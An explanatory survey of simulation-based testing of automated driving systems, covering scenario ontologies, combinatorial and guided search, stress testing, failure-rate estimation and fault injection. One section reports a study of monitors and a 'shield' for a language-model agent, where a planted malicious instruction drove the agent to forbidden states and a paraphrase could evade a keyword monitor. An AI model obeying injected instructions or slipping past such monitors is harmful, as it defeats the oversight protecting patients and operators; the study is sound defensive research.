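In Wotawa's slides on emergency brakes, test 70 ends without a crash on a dry road but with a crash on a wet one. The ontology that Klück and colleagues published a year later covers only moving objects, not roads, traffic signs or weather, so no test set generated from it, whether pairwise or exhaustive, could reveal a failure that depends on a wet road. Klück and colleagues list this omission as a threat to their results and plan to add what is missing.

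Testers may also leave something out because it seems irrelevant. *Enhancing Scenario-based Testing for Automated Driving Systems* notes that scenario models often omit road users who don't directly affect the tested car. These road users may still affect it indirectly. For example, a cyclist in the next lane who never comes near the car can hide a pedestrian from its camera or make another driver swerve.

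Constraints can have the same effect as missing concepts. The rule about motorways looks harmless because pedestrians aren't allowed there. But drivers get out of broken-down cars, road workers stand behind cones and people walk away from crashes. The rule confuses what the law forbids with what can't happen. It would be safer to distinguish three kinds of constraint:

- Some combinations are physically or logically impossible. Two cars can't occupy the same space, and a pedestrian who isn't there can't have a speed. Testers can remove these without losing anything. The examples of constraints that Klück and colleagues give are of this kind.
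- Some are illegal or unusual. These belong in the tests, because other people's mistakes are among the things a safe car has to cope with.
- Some lie outside the operational design domain. A car designed only for clear weather doesn't have to drive well in fog, but it may still have to notice the fog and stop safely. These need separate tests with a different oracle.

Saving time is a weak reason to exclude a real danger such as pedestrians on a motorway, and excluding them doesn't always save time. In the small example, it raises the number of tests needed from nine to 11. In larger models, it can raise or lower the number, so testers have to calculate the effect.

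Bruto da Costa, Irvine and colleagues (2024), in *Ontology-based Scenario Generation for Automated Driving Systems Verification and Validation*, generate scenarios from an ontology together with the rules of the road. Testers can use a rule such as "give way to pedestrians at a crossing" to determine what the tested car should do, which helps with the oracle. The rule becomes a problem only if testers also assume that all other road users obey it.

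### Drafts from language models

Writing an ontology by hand takes a long time and can leave gaps. A large language model can draft one from a standard or a highway code, suggest missing concepts, or turn "a child runs out from behind a bus" into a scenario file. It can also produce physically impossible scenarios, such as one with a pedestrian inside a wall.

Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, propose to use language models as assistants whose work other programs must check. The checks on a drafted specification should cover:

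- whether it follows the grammar of the format
- whether each value has the right type, such as a number for a speed
- whether all its conditions can be true at once
- whether each part goes back to a requirement
- whether it agrees with how the system has been observed to behave

A program can apply the first three checks with certainty. If a draft places two cars in the same space, the constraints contradict each other and a solver rejects it. The other two are harder because someone has to decide whether the draft expresses what a sentence in a requirement means. Zheng and colleagues also warn that the match between real things and an ontology's concepts is often incomplete in open environments such as public roads.

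Their paper sets out a research agenda and provides no evidence that the approach works. Practitioners also see a problem with the quality of test cases written by language models, which is one of seven needs identified in *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). The survey covered 100 people who test or study automated driving, 59% of them from research institutes. It recorded their opinions and experience, so it doesn't show how often such tests are wrong.

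A single error rate would not show how many of the drafted scenarios are usable. Suppose a language model drafts 1,000 scenarios and the formal rules reject 200, or 20%. The testers still don't know how many of the other 800 match their request. If they asked for a child who runs out from behind a bus, a draft with the child standing in full view on the pavement would still satisfy every rule. They also don't know how many of the 200 rejected scenarios were realistic. A rule against pedestrians on motorways would reject a stranded driver on foot, even if the model had included a realistic case that the engineers forgot.

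To measure both kinds of error, people would have to compare a random sample of the accepted and rejected drafts with the original requests. Until a team publishes such figures for its own model and rules, it is sensible to use language models only to suggest additions to an ontology, which engineers then review. A bad suggestion wastes a few minutes of reading, which is less harmful than the false confidence created by a bad test that passes.

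### Do failures in learned systems involve only a few factors?

Pairwise testing assumes that software failures depend on combinations of only a few factors. Klück and colleagues cite studies of servers, databases and similar programs in which combinations of four to six factors were enough to reveal every known fault. They also cite a comparison by Wu and colleagues, in which combinatorial testing detected failures better than random testing in 98% of 1,683 test scenarios.

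The assumption makes sense for programs that people write by hand. A typical fault lies in a branch such as "if it is raining and the road user is a cyclist". Two factors are enough to reach that branch. Every test with rain and a cyclist fails, whatever the other factors are, so a pairwise set must find the fault.

A neural network has no such branch. It adds up many small influences, so several mild difficulties can together cause a failure that none of them causes alone. Suppose a network gives a clearly visible pedestrian a score of 0.9 and reports anyone who scores above 0.5. Fog, dark clothing and a partly hidden body each lower the score by 0.15. Any two of them leave it at 0.6, and the network still reports the pedestrian. All three lower it to 0.45, and the network misses the pedestrian. If there were six difficulties and each lowered the score by 0.07, only all six together would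 cause a miss. Real networks don't add up this neatly, but the example shows why testing every pair of difficulties doesn't guarantee much.

Real crashes also suggest that several factors can matter at once. In Wotawa's reading, four mattered in a Tesla crash in Taiwan in 2020: a bridge before the truck, a curved lane, the truck's white colour and a driver who didn't react. Testers could check this reading in a simulator, but they would first need an ontology that includes truck colour.

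Some researchers therefore build ontologies around what a network finds difficult. *Using ontologies for dataset engineering in automotive AI applications* describes an ontology that includes visual features important to neural networks, and uses it to create a synthetic set of test images. Gladisch and colleagues (2020) apply combinatorial coverage to collections of images. Their method shows developers which combinations of factors are missing, and so what to photograph or simulate next, but it doesn't show how many factors a failure involves.

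Testers can cover larger combinations, but the number of tests rises steeply. If every factor has *v* values, *t*-way testing needs at least *v*^*t* tests. For factors with ten values, that's at least 100 tests for pairs, 1,000 for combinations of three and a million for combinations of six. When Klück and colleagues went from pairs to three-way combinations, the number of tests rose from 978 to 21,418. At five minutes per run on one computer, the smaller set takes about three and a half days and the larger one more than ten weeks. Testers with less time can run the pairwise set first and then use its results to guide a search for more failures.

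Klück and colleagues say that how many factors tests of driving systems need to combine is an open question. Their own results could help to answer it, because testers could take each of the 1,851 crashes of brake 1 and change one factor at a time to see which changes prevent the crash. If two or three factors usually decide the outcome, testing small combinations is enough for that brake. The team lists a detailed analysis of this kind as future work. Testers would have to repeat it for a brake with a different neural network, which may fail in different situations.

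## How are failures searched for and recognised?

If a test oracle reports only "pass" or "fail", a search program can't determine which of two passing runs came closer to failing. Testers therefore score each run against each safety rule. The score, called *robustness*, is positive if the run obeyed the rule and negative if it broke it.

For the rule "always keep more than 2 metres away from other road users", the robustness is the smallest distance in the whole run minus 2 metres. If the smallest distance is 3.1 metres, the run scores 1.1. If it is 1.5 metres, the run scores −0.5, even if the car stayed much farther away for the rest of the run.

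Longer rules are scored in the same way. A rule that must always hold gets its lowest score in the run, and a rule that must hold at some point gets its highest. Two rules joined by "and" get the lower of their two scores. Suppose the car must also stop within 10 seconds, and it stops after 9.6. That rule scores 0.4, so the run scores 0.4 instead of 1.1. But the 0.4 is in seconds and the 1.1 is in metres, so someone has to decide how to convert between them before the two scores can be compared.

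The score also does not measure how serious a violation is. A car that passes 1.5 metres from a pedestrian gets −0.5 whether it is travelling at walking pace or at 70 km/h.

### When the verdict is wrong

A car travelling at 50 km/h needs 13.8 metres to stop, even if it brakes at once at 7 metres per second squared. If a pedestrian steps out 10 metres ahead and the car has no room to swerve, it fails the test whatever its software does. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) call this *false rejection* in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*. They argue that most methods for generating critical tests ignore how hard the car can brake and accelerate, and so produce scenarios it could not have handled. Testers can avoid this by first calculating whether any response could have prevented the failure.

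The opposite error is *false acceptance*. If a car reaches a green light at a speed that lets it drive straight through, it passes the test whether or not its software detected the light. A useful test has to make the car change what it is doing.

The team also tested eight openly available driving systems and found that most could pass a hard test but fail an easier version of it. Testers therefore can't run only the hardest cases and assume a system will pass the easier ones.

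Software that labels failures makes mistakes. *Bug2Scenario* (2026) reports 1,000 runs of DriveFuzz, a tool that alters driving scenarios to provoke failures. The tool recorded at least one broken rule in 169 runs. People who checked these runs disagreed with the recorded labels in 13 and were uncertain about 19 more. Most of the failures involved red lights, and only 23 runs had a collision label, so the count of 169 failures is a misleading measure of danger.

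### Simulate, score, choose again

A guided search uses the scores to decide what to simulate next:

1. Choose a scenario, for example at random or from a pairwise test set.
2. Simulate it.
3. Calculate its robustness.
4. Choose a new scenario, usually a variation of the ones with the lowest scores.
5. Repeat until the time runs out.

If the same car is travelling at 50 km/h and its software needs half a second to react, it travels 6.9 metres before braking and another 13.8 while braking, 20.7 in total. The search varies how far ahead of the car the pedestrian steps out and stops.

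| Run | Pedestrian steps out | Smallest distance | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 m ahead | 19.3 m | 17.3 |
| 2 | 45 m ahead | 24.3 m | 22.3 |
| 3 | 30 m ahead | 9.3 m | 7.3 |
| 4 | 24 m ahead | 3.3 m | 1.3 |
| 5 | 21 m ahead | 0.3 m | −1.7 |

Run 2 scores higher than run 1, so the search reverses direction and moves the pedestrian closer. It finds a violation in the fifth run, and if it continues, it finds crashes. Crashes with the pedestrian between 13.8 and 20.7 metres ahead are informative, because faster-reacting software could have prevented them. Below 13.8 metres, braking could not have prevented the crash. Both kinds of crash score −2, because the smallest distance is zero in every crash.

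Real searches vary many factors at once. A *genetic algorithm* keeps the scenarios with the lowest scores, combines them and makes small random changes. *Bayesian optimisation* fits a statistical model to the scores so far to predict which untried scenario is most worth simulating. Both work best when similar scenarios get similar scores. If a neural network suddenly stops recognising a person at a certain angle, the scores just before that angle may not show that a failure is close.

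### Scenic and VerifAI

A search needs a precise description of what it may vary. Scenic is a programming language for writing such descriptions. A Scenic program describes a distribution of scenes, and each run draws one at random.

*VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019) uses a program to recreate a 2017 crash in Tempe, Arizona. A self-driving car was going straight through a junction when a driver turning left hit it. Two lanes of stopped traffic had hidden the cars from each other. The program places the self-driving car in its lane and the other car in the turning lane. It then places one stopped car up to half a metre to either side of a chosen point, and another 5 to 8 metres behind that. By simulating many such scenes, the team could work out how early a warning from a "smart" junction would have to arrive for the self-driving car to avoid the crash reliably.

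The VerifAI toolkit searches these distributions. It sends a scene to the simulator, scores the run against rules written in a formal language, and uses the score to choose the next scene. It can also sample without feedback. Guided search tends to find many similar failures quickly, while sampling without feedback is better for collecting varied ones.

In another experiment, a broken-down car and some traffic cones blocked the road. A neural network estimated the distance to the cones, and the tested car was supposed to change lanes once they were less than 15 metres away. VerifAI could vary the positions and directions of all the objects, the colour of the broken-down car, and the tested car's speed and reaction time. Its tests showed that the network failed to detect the cones when the broken-down car behind them was orange. The tested car then changed lanes too late and hit the broken-down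 car.

VerifAI stores such failures in a table with a column for each factor. Developers can look for values that recur, such as the colour orange, and generate new training images from them. Engineers have since used the two tools to choose scenarios for a real test track.

### Searching for likely failures

A search for the lowest score can produce an implausible accident. Almost any car will crash if an oncoming driver swerves into its lane at the last moment. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) give this example in *Adaptive Stress Testing* to explain why their method looks for the *most likely* path to a failure.

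The method treats everything that happens by chance in the simulation, such as wind, sensor noise and the moves of other road users, as a series of disturbances. If the disturbances are independent of one another, the probability of the whole series is the product of their separate probabilities:

*P* = *p*(*x*₁) · *p*(*x*₂) · … · *p*(*x*ₜ)

Suppose one crash requires a driver to swerve, which has a probability of 1 in a million. Another requires a pedestrian who hesitates (1 in 10), a distance reading that is a metre too long (1 in 20) and a slightly wet road (1 in 10). The probability of all three is 1 in 2,000, so the second crash is 500 times as likely as the first. It is probably also more useful to the developers, because better software might have prevented it.

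The program uses reinforcement learning to find a likely series of disturbances that leads to a failure. It chooses the disturbances step by step and receives a higher reward for reaching a failure and for choosing likely disturbances. One version needs only to control the simulator's random numbers, so testers can use it even if they can't see the simulator's internal state. Another version runs two systems side by side and looks for failures that occur in one but not the other, which helps testers check whether an update has made a system worse.

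Lee and colleagues developed the method for aircraft. They tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of an impending collision, in simulated encounters between two or three aircraft. They also compared it with TCAS, the system it replaces, and reported the most likely near-collisions to the ACAS X developers.

In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020), Moss, Lee and colleagues applied adaptive stress testing to the software that predicts an aircraft's path. Their search found more failures than the methods they compared it with, and those failures were more likely to occur. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extends the method to cars and reports that a neural network used less computing than the original search algorithm and found failures that were more likely to occur.

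### How often would the failure happen?

Even the most likely failure may be extremely rare, and a count of failures says nothing about their frequency, because the search went looking for them. *Importance sampling* corrects for this by giving each result a weight that undoes the overrepresentation of dangerous situations:

estimated failure rate = (1/*N*) · Σ *f*(*x*ᵢ) · *p*(*x*ᵢ) / *q*(*x*ᵢ)

- *N* is the number of simulated runs.
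- *f*(*x*ᵢ) is 1 if run *i* failed and 0 if it passed.
- *p*(*x*ᵢ) is how often that situation occurs in reality.
- *q*(*x*ᵢ) is how often the testers simulated it.

Suppose that in one of every 1,000 crossings, the pedestrian steps out when the car is already close. The testers simulate 500 of these late crossings and 500 ordinary ones.

| Crossing | Real share | Simulated share | Weight | Crashes | Adds to the estimate |
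|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.002 | 100 | 100 × 0.002 / 1,000 = 0.0002 |
| Ordinary | 0.999 | 0.5 | 1.998 | 0 | 0 |

The car crashed in 10% of the runs, but the estimated real rate is one crash in 5,000 crossings. If the testers had simulated 1,000 crossings at their real frequencies, they would have had only one late crossing on average and an 82% chance of seeing no crash.

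As with simulated miles, the accuracy of the estimate depends on the assumed real share of late crossings. If one crossing in 100 is late instead of one in 1,000, the same 1,000 runs give a rate of one crash in 500. The true share may differ between a motorway service area and the street outside a school.

The ordinary crossings are a second source of error. After 500 runs without a crash, testers can be 95% confident only that the crash rate in ordinary crossings is below about 0.6%, which is 30 times the overall estimate. A single crash in those 500 runs would have raised the estimate elevenfold, so testers can't devote nearly all their runs to dangerous situations.

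Few teams attempt such estimates. Most of the 32 studies surveyed by Zhong and colleagues aim to find more failures, more severe failures, or the first failure sooner. Norden and colleagues are an exception. They used importance sampling to estimate how often openpilot, an open-source driver assistance system, gets into critical situations in CARLA.

### Starting from near misses

Much of a simulated drive is uneventful but still takes time to run. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Naziri, Stocco and colleagues, 2025) presents Foresee, a tool that saves time by reusing runs that ended without a failure. Foresee uses each vehicle's position, speed and steering to predict where that vehicle might have come close to hitting the tested car. It then simulates the few seconds around each predicted near miss again with a small change, such as a different model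 of car or a different steering angle for the nearest vehicle.

The team tested two driving systems, InterFuser and Transfuser, on 120 routes in CARLA, leaving out routes where a system already failed. They compared Foresee with random choice and with SelfOracle, which treats a moment as risky if the camera image looks unlike its training images. The three methods took 34,416 short simulations, or about nine days of computing. The table gives the average number of collisions over three repetitions, for 10-second clips and up to four near misses per route.

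| Driving system | Random | SelfOracle | Foresee |
|---|---|---|---|
| InterFuser | 33 | 65 | 94 |
| Transfuser | 21 | 23 | 28 |
| Both | 53 | 88 | 122 |

Foresee was clearly better than random choice on InterFuser, but only very slightly better on Transfuser. The team also tested every second of every InterFuser route, which found 233 collisions but took 66.5 hours, compared with 6.4 for Foresee. Foresee missed about 60% of the collisions that this kind of change could produce, but found more than four times as many per hour.

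It is less clear whether the collisions are realistic. The team says its changes are slight and stay within what CARLA allows, but it describes choosing the neighbour's steering angle at random between −1 and 1, CARLA's full range from hard left to hard right. About 90 of Foresee's 122 collisions were side collisions with another vehicle, and in some of these the neighbour may have swerved into a car that could not escape. The oracle counts a collision whether or not the tested car could have avoided it.

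Tests of Apollo, Baidu's driving software, revealed a clearer fault. When another vehicle edged into its lane, Apollo steered away sharply, weaved from side to side and eventually left the lane. In 21 of 30 failures, it hit a fixed object such as a wall, a pole or a bench. Developers can act on this fault, because a car should be able to avoid another vehicle without losing control.

### A hundred crashes or thirteen?

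A search that follows its lowest scores often finds the same crash repeatedly. *From Conflicts to Collisions* (2026) examines 100 consecutive steps of AV-Fuzzer, a tool that uses a genetic algorithm, and finds that the number of collisions kept rising while their variety stayed low. It proposes searching first for many kinds of near-collision, then turning each into a crash.

In *Causality-aware Safety Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Tang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) try to measure variety by cause. At each moment of a run, their tool, Causal-Fuzzer, records which of 32 areas around the tested car contain another vehicle, what the tested car is doing and whether there is a collision. A statistical method then infers which of these influence one another. One pattern might be "vehicles ahead and behind on the right, tested car accelerating, collision". The tool keeps scenarios that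 produce new patterns and mostly alters the vehicles that appear to have the most influence.

The team tested Apollo in four situations: following a lane, changing lanes, going straight through a junction without traffic lights, and turning left at one. Each method ran twice in each situation, for 10 hours each time. The table gives the averages per run.

| Method | Violations | Distinct patterns | Scenarios before the first violation |
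|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 7.5 | 5.6 | 79 |
| AV-Fuzzer | 36.4 | 6.8 | 93 |
| DoppelTest | 42.4 | 5.5 | 72 |
| Causal-Fuzzer | 98.4 | 12.9 | 32 |

Causal-Fuzzer's 98 violations fall into about 13 patterns. Random testing found almost as many patterns as AV-Fuzzer and DoppelTest, though it found only about a fifth as many violations. The two older tools were therefore hardly better than random testing at showing a developer how many different things are wrong, and comparing violation counts would hide this.

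Causal-Fuzzer's lead is less certain than it looks. The comparison counts the same patterns that the tool uses to guide its search, which favours it, and two runs per situation are few for a random process. The violation totals also include collisions caused by other vehicles, although the tool records which vehicle was at fault. Two patterns may come from the same software fault. To count faults, developers would have to repair one and see which crashes disappear.

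### Skipping runs that will probably pass

Testers could save even more time if they could predict the result of a run. In *The Role of Road Features and Vehicle Dynamics*, Crespo-Rodriguez, Birchler and colleagues (2026) selected 6,122 tests, half of them failures, from more than 32,000 simulated tests in which a car had to stay in its lane on a winding road. They trained programs to predict the result from the shape of the road, the car's behaviour or both.

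The predictions were best when they used both the road's shape and the car's behaviour, such as its speed and steering. But the car's behaviour is known only once the test is running, so for a new road, testers have to rely on shape alone. After a software update, they could use the old version's behaviour on the same road, although this may mislead them where the update changed how the car drives.

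### When the system under test is a language-model agent

An agent based on a language model acts by calling tools, such as a program that plans a route or shares a file. In *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026) tested a simulated decision aid for evacuating casualties. The agent reads requests, chooses landing zones, asks for clearance and manages patients' records. The simulated environment consists of a map, the records, the permissions and the computer networks that hold them.

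Often a failure comes from a sequence of calls, none of which breaks a rule by itself. Suppose the agent requests a protective medical marking for an aircraft, plans a route across the front line, and adds ammunition to the cargo in a free-text note. Each step can be acceptable on its own, but carrying ammunition across the line under that marking is misuse. To detect this, an oracle has to judge the whole sequence rather than one call at a time.

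The team records every step as an event with a time, the actor, the kind of event, the tool, its inputs and any labels. Three monitors read this *event trace*:

- The spatial monitor checks where aircraft may fly and where records may end up.
- The temporal monitor checks order and time limits, such as clearance before launch.
- The semantic monitor checks what texts say, for instance whether a summary still identifies a patient.

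Each monitor returns "satisfied", "presumably satisfied", "presumably violated" or "violated", and the worst verdict becomes the overall result. A program called a *shield* also uses the monitors to prevent violations. It first tries each call on a copy of the simulated environment and carries it out only if the verdict is acceptable.

The team wrote nine sequences that end in a violation and nine harmless ones, with 65 tool calls in total.

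| Check | Violations that got through | Harmless sequences refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Any one monitor | 7 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Any two monitors | 3 to 5 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| All three, blocking definite violations | 1 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| All three, blocking presumed violations too | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Each call judged separately | 6 of 9 | 3 of 9 |

Nine violations are too few to rule out a true miss rate as high as 30%, so the team generated 400 more scenarios by varying distances, delays, permissions and texts. The three monitors caught every violation and allowed every harmless scenario, which puts the miss rate below about 2% for scenarios of these kinds. An early version had refused all 33 harmless scenarios of one kind because of a programming error that the hand-written sequences hadn't revealed.

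The researchers wrote both the rules and the violations, so the tests suit the monitors. The semantic monitor only checks for words on a fixed list, so a paraphrase could get past it. The shield protects only against actions that pass through it, and the researchers found and fixed gaps that let actions bypass it late in the study.

Those tests used prepared sequences of calls. In a smaller experiment, a language model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, chose the calls. When the team planted a malicious instruction in its input, the model reached a forbidden state in 6 of 12 runs without the shield and in none of 12 with it. Without the planted instruction, it reached one in 1 of 12 unshielded runs. Because the experiment used one small model and only 12 runs per condition, it is weak evidence about larger models.

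In 400 runs with a simple scripted planner that didn't take the rules into account, the shield cut violations from 77% to zero but also reduced the share of runs that delivered the patient's record from 100% to 85%. In the abandoned runs, no permitted destination was within reach, so refusing was the correct result. An oracle that checked only whether the agent finished its task would have counted these runs as failures.

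The team varied its scenarios at random instead of using a score to guide the search, though some of the rules would allow one. For example, if an urgent casualty has to leave within 60 minutes and the aircraft takes off after 52, the robustness is 8 minutes, and a search could look for delays that use up that margin. A rule about what a text reveals has no such natural scale, so a guided search would first need a way to measure how close a harmless summary comes to identifying a patient.

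## What does fault injection show?

Fault injection deliberately introduces an error into the car itself, such as a frozen camera image, whereas a guided search changes what happens around the car. Injecting such a fault into a real car at 70 km/h would be dangerous.

To describe a fault precisely, testers specify four things:

- its place, such as the front camera
- its type, such as an image that stops updating
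- its start, such as 12 seconds into the run
- its duration, such as half a second

A *transient* fault goes away by itself, an *intermittent* one comes and goes, and a *permanent* one lasts until someone repairs it.

Testers first run the scenario without the fault (a *golden run*), then repeat it with the fault and compare the two. If the car stops 3 metres from a pedestrian in the golden run and 1 metre away with the fault, the fault reduced the gap by 2 metres. If identical runs give different results in the simulator, testers need many golden runs to find out how much the distance varies without the fault.

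### Where testers inject faults

| Place | Example of a fault | What the test examines |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor data | A camera drops images | Whether the software notices or tolerates bad input |
| Messages and timing | A list of objects arrives half a second late | Whether the car acts on old information |
| Processor and memory | One bit changes during a calculation | Whether an arithmetic error reaches the brakes |
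| Neural network | A weight or an activation has the wrong value | Whether the network still steers sensibly |
| Commands | The throttle jumps from 0.2 to 0.6 | Whether the software can correct the car's movement in time |

*Weights* are the numbers a neural network has learned, and *activations* are the intermediate results it calculates from each image. A wrong activation usually affects one image, while a wrong weight affects every image until the software reloads the network.

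A single wrong bit can be harmless or disastrous. Many computers store a weight as 32 bits: one for the sign, eight for the size (the exponent) and 23 for the digits. Flipping the last digit bit of a weight of 0.5 changes it to 0.50000006, while flipping the highest exponent bit changes it to about 1.7 × 10³⁸.

*AVFI* (Jha, Banerjee and colleagues, 2019) describes a tool of the same name, which the team first presented in 2018. The tool can inject faults into sensor data, hardware, timing and neural networks. The team tried it in the simulator CARLA on a car whose neural network turns images from one camera into driving commands. For each kind of fault, AVFI measures how often the car completes its journey in time, how many traffic violations and accidents it has per kilometre, and how long after the fault the first violation occurs. The last measure shows the time available for a backup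 system to step in.

In preliminary results, traffic violations per kilometre rose significantly when the team delayed the network's commands by up to 30 frames, or 2 seconds. *Kayotee* (Jha, Tsai and colleagues, 2019) presents a later tool from some of the same researchers. The tool can also flip bits directly in the car's processors, according to the survey *Machine Learning Testing* (2019).

### Is the car broken, or just bad at driving?

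AVFI's "data faults" include both broken sensors and bad weather, which need different remedies. A network that misses a pedestrian in fog may have no fault and be behaving as trained. The remedy is then better training or a rule against driving in fog. If a cracked lens hides the pedestrian, the car needs a way to detect the damage. Developers therefore cannot tell from a poor score in this class which remedy they need.

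Car safety has separate standards for the two problems. ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electronics, while ISO 21448, which the SMIRK team used, covers hazards that arise without any malfunction.

Golden runs, which simulate the same scenario without the fault, help to separate crashes caused by the fault from those with another cause. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2025) simulated a car crossing a junction without traffic lights. The car crashed in about 1% of 8,695 runs without injected errors. In another 9,661 runs, altering the information that the car's perception software passed to its driving software roughly tripled the odds of a crash and reduced the average smallest distance to another vehicle from 8.6 to 7.0 metres.

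| Injected error | Odds of a crash, compared with no error |
|---|---|
| The car misses a vehicle | 5.2 times |
| The car is blind in one direction | 4.9 times |
| All directions are wrong by 5 to 25 degrees | 2.5 times |
| The car detects a vehicle that isn't there | 2.2 times |
| Information arrives late | 1.8 times |
| Positions are shifted sideways or lengthways | 1.5 times (could be chance) |

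The results behind these averages vary widely. A delay of 20 simulation steps had no clear effect, but a delay of 40 tripled the odds. Turning everything 25 degrees to the right raised the odds sevenfold, whereas turning it to the left made no significant difference. The team suspects this is related to the junction's layout and the direction of traffic. They tested only one junction, so the ranking could differ at another.

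Because the team injected only the symptom, their results apply equally to a broken camera and to a working network that misses a car. This makes the method easy to use on different vehicles, but developers must still find out how often each symptom occurs and why.

### Half a second at the wrong moment

A car travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) and braking at 6 m/s² needs 20² / (2 × 6) = 33.3 metres to stop. A fault that delays braking by half a second adds 10 metres.

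| Distance to the obstacle | Distance left over without the fault | With the fault |
|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 6.7 m | Crash at about 23 km/h |
| 60 m | 26.7 m | 16.7 m |

The same fault causes a crash in one case and has no consequences in the other. Testers who inject it at a random moment will almost always see the harmless case.

To see how rarely they would find the crash, suppose the fault freezes the car's commands once, for half a second, during a ten-minute drive. At one point in the drive, an obstacle appears 40 metres ahead. The car can travel 6.7 metres before braking and still stop in time, and it covers that distance in a third of a second. It therefore crashes only if the freeze has more than a third of a second left when the obstacle appears, so the freeze must have begun within the previous sixth of a second. A freeze that begins after the car has started braking merely repeats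 the command to brake.

If a fault causes a crash only during one particular sixth of a second in a ten-minute drive, testers who inject it at random times would need 3,600 runs on average to find the crash. That is 25 days of continuous driving in a simulator that runs at normal speed. If they first calculate when the car has the least distance to spare, they can inject the fault at that moment and find the crash in one run.

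### Asking what a fault would have done

Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019), in *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, present DriveFI, a program that automates this calculation. It is more ambitious than AVFI, because it chooses which faults to inject as well as injecting them. It works in five steps:

1. It simulates a drive without faults and records the software's variables at every frame.
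2. For each frame, it calculates the car's safety margin.
3. For each possible fault, it predicts what the margin would have been if the fault had occurred in that frame.
4. It keeps the faults that turn a positive margin into zero or less.
5. It injects those faults in the simulator, one at a time, to see whether they really are dangerous.

The safety margin is

*δ* = *d*_safe − *d*_stop

where *d*_safe is how far the car can travel before it hits something and *d*_stop is its stopping distance. With an obstacle 40 metres ahead, the car in the earlier example has a margin of 6.7 metres. DriveFI also calculates a sideways margin, which treats the edges of the lane as obstacles.

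The prediction in step 3 comes from a *Bayesian network*, a set of variables connected by arrows from causes to effects, with probabilities that describe each link. The team arranged the arrows to match the driving software, where what the car perceives influences the planned command, the planned command influences the actual throttle, and the throttle influences the speed. The network covers three successive frames. The team estimated the probabilities from simulated drives with and without random faults.

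Suppose the throttle was really 0.2, and the program has to predict the effect of setting it to 0.6 instead. Statisticians call this a *counterfactual query*, a question about what would have happened if one thing had been different. The program sets the throttle to 0.6 and removes the arrows that lead into it, because the fault now determines its value. Everything the throttle doesn't affect, such as the car ahead, keeps its recorded value. The program then calculates the most likely speed and direction in the next frame, and uses them to work out the new stopping distance. Looking up other moments with a throttle of 0.6 would be misleading, since cars accelerate mostly when the road ahead is clear.

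In one of the team's examples, a car is travelling at 33.5 metres per second on a motorway when another driver moves into its lane. The margin shrinks from 20 metres to 2 metres, a distance the car covers in 0.06 seconds. If the throttle jumps from 0.2 to 0.6 at that moment, even full braking can't prevent a crash.

### What DriveFI found

The team injected random faults into two driving systems, NVIDIA's DriveAV and version 3.0 of Baidu's Apollo. They ran the Bayesian search only on Apollo, in three city scenarios in CARLA.

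In tests of DriveAV, researchers flipped bits in the graphics processor 2,400 times. Only 1.9% of these faults changed a driving command without warning, and none endangered the car. The software recalculates its commands many times a second, so a wrong value is soon replaced, and it smooths sudden changes. In all, about 5,000 random injections over several weeks revealed no hazard, which the researchers defined as coming within 1 metre of an obstacle ahead or straying 0.8 metres from the centre of the lane.

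The Bayesian search selected 561 faults in Apollo in less than four hours. Of these, 460 (82%) led to a hazard when injected, and 95% of the hazards were accidents with a pedestrian. Each fault lasted one frame, about 0.13 seconds. All the faults came from 68 of the 7,200 frames, mostly when a pedestrian first appeared, when the car was starting to brake or when it was in a bend. The search found no faults in the scenario where no vehicle shared the car's lane.

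The most common dangerous faults affected the throttle (24%), the input to the program that smooths the commands (18%), and the type the car assigned to a detected object (15%).

Jha and colleagues calculate that simulating every fault would take 615 days, 3,690 times as long as their four-hour search. Including the 54 hours it took to simulate the selected faults lowers that ratio to about 250. The Bayesian network also needed training data from at least 820 runs with random faults, which would take about five days at nine minutes each. The total of a week or two is still much less than 615 days, which would cover only one of the three scenarios.

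The comparison with random injection is also less dramatic than it looks. Of the 295,200 possible single-frame faults in the three scenarios, 460 are confirmed hazards, or about one in 640. At that rate, 5,000 random choices from the same list would include about eight hazards. The actual random tests found none, at least partly because they included the 2,400 bit flips in DriveAV, a different system with a different kind of fault.

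Nobody knows how many dangerous faults the search missed, because the team simulated only the faults the search selected. The team could have estimated the number by also simulating a random sample of the rejected faults.

### Learning how the software responds

A Bayesian network suits questions about quantities, such as how far a car will travel. Some safety requirements instead concern the order of events, such as a requirement that a controller switch to a safe mode after it loses a sensor. In *Virtualized-Fault Injection Testing*, Khosrowjerdi, Meinke and Rasmusson (2018) test requirements of this kind with a method they developed. They run automotive software on an emulated processor and inject faults through a debugger, which can stop a program and change its memory.

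A learning program uses the responses to build a model of states, such as "normal" and "safe mode", and the events that lead from one to another. A second program checks whether the model can break the requirement. If it can, the testers run the same sequence of inputs and faults on the software itself. This shows whether the violation is real or the model is wrong, in which case the new result improves the model.

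Moradi, Oakes and Denil propose a related method in *Machine Learning-assisted Fault Injection*. Their learned model also consists of states, with a probability for each change of state, and it predicts which faults will be catastrophic.

Running the suspicious cases on the real software removes false alarms from both DriveFI's results and those of Khosrowjerdi and colleagues. But it misses violations that the learned model fails to predict, so finding no faults is weaker evidence than finding many.

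### Two wrong bits in a driving network

More recent work applies the same idea inside neural networks. *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the network that drives openpilot, the open-source driver assistance system, by flipping two bits in its weights. There are more than 53 billion possible combinations of such flips.

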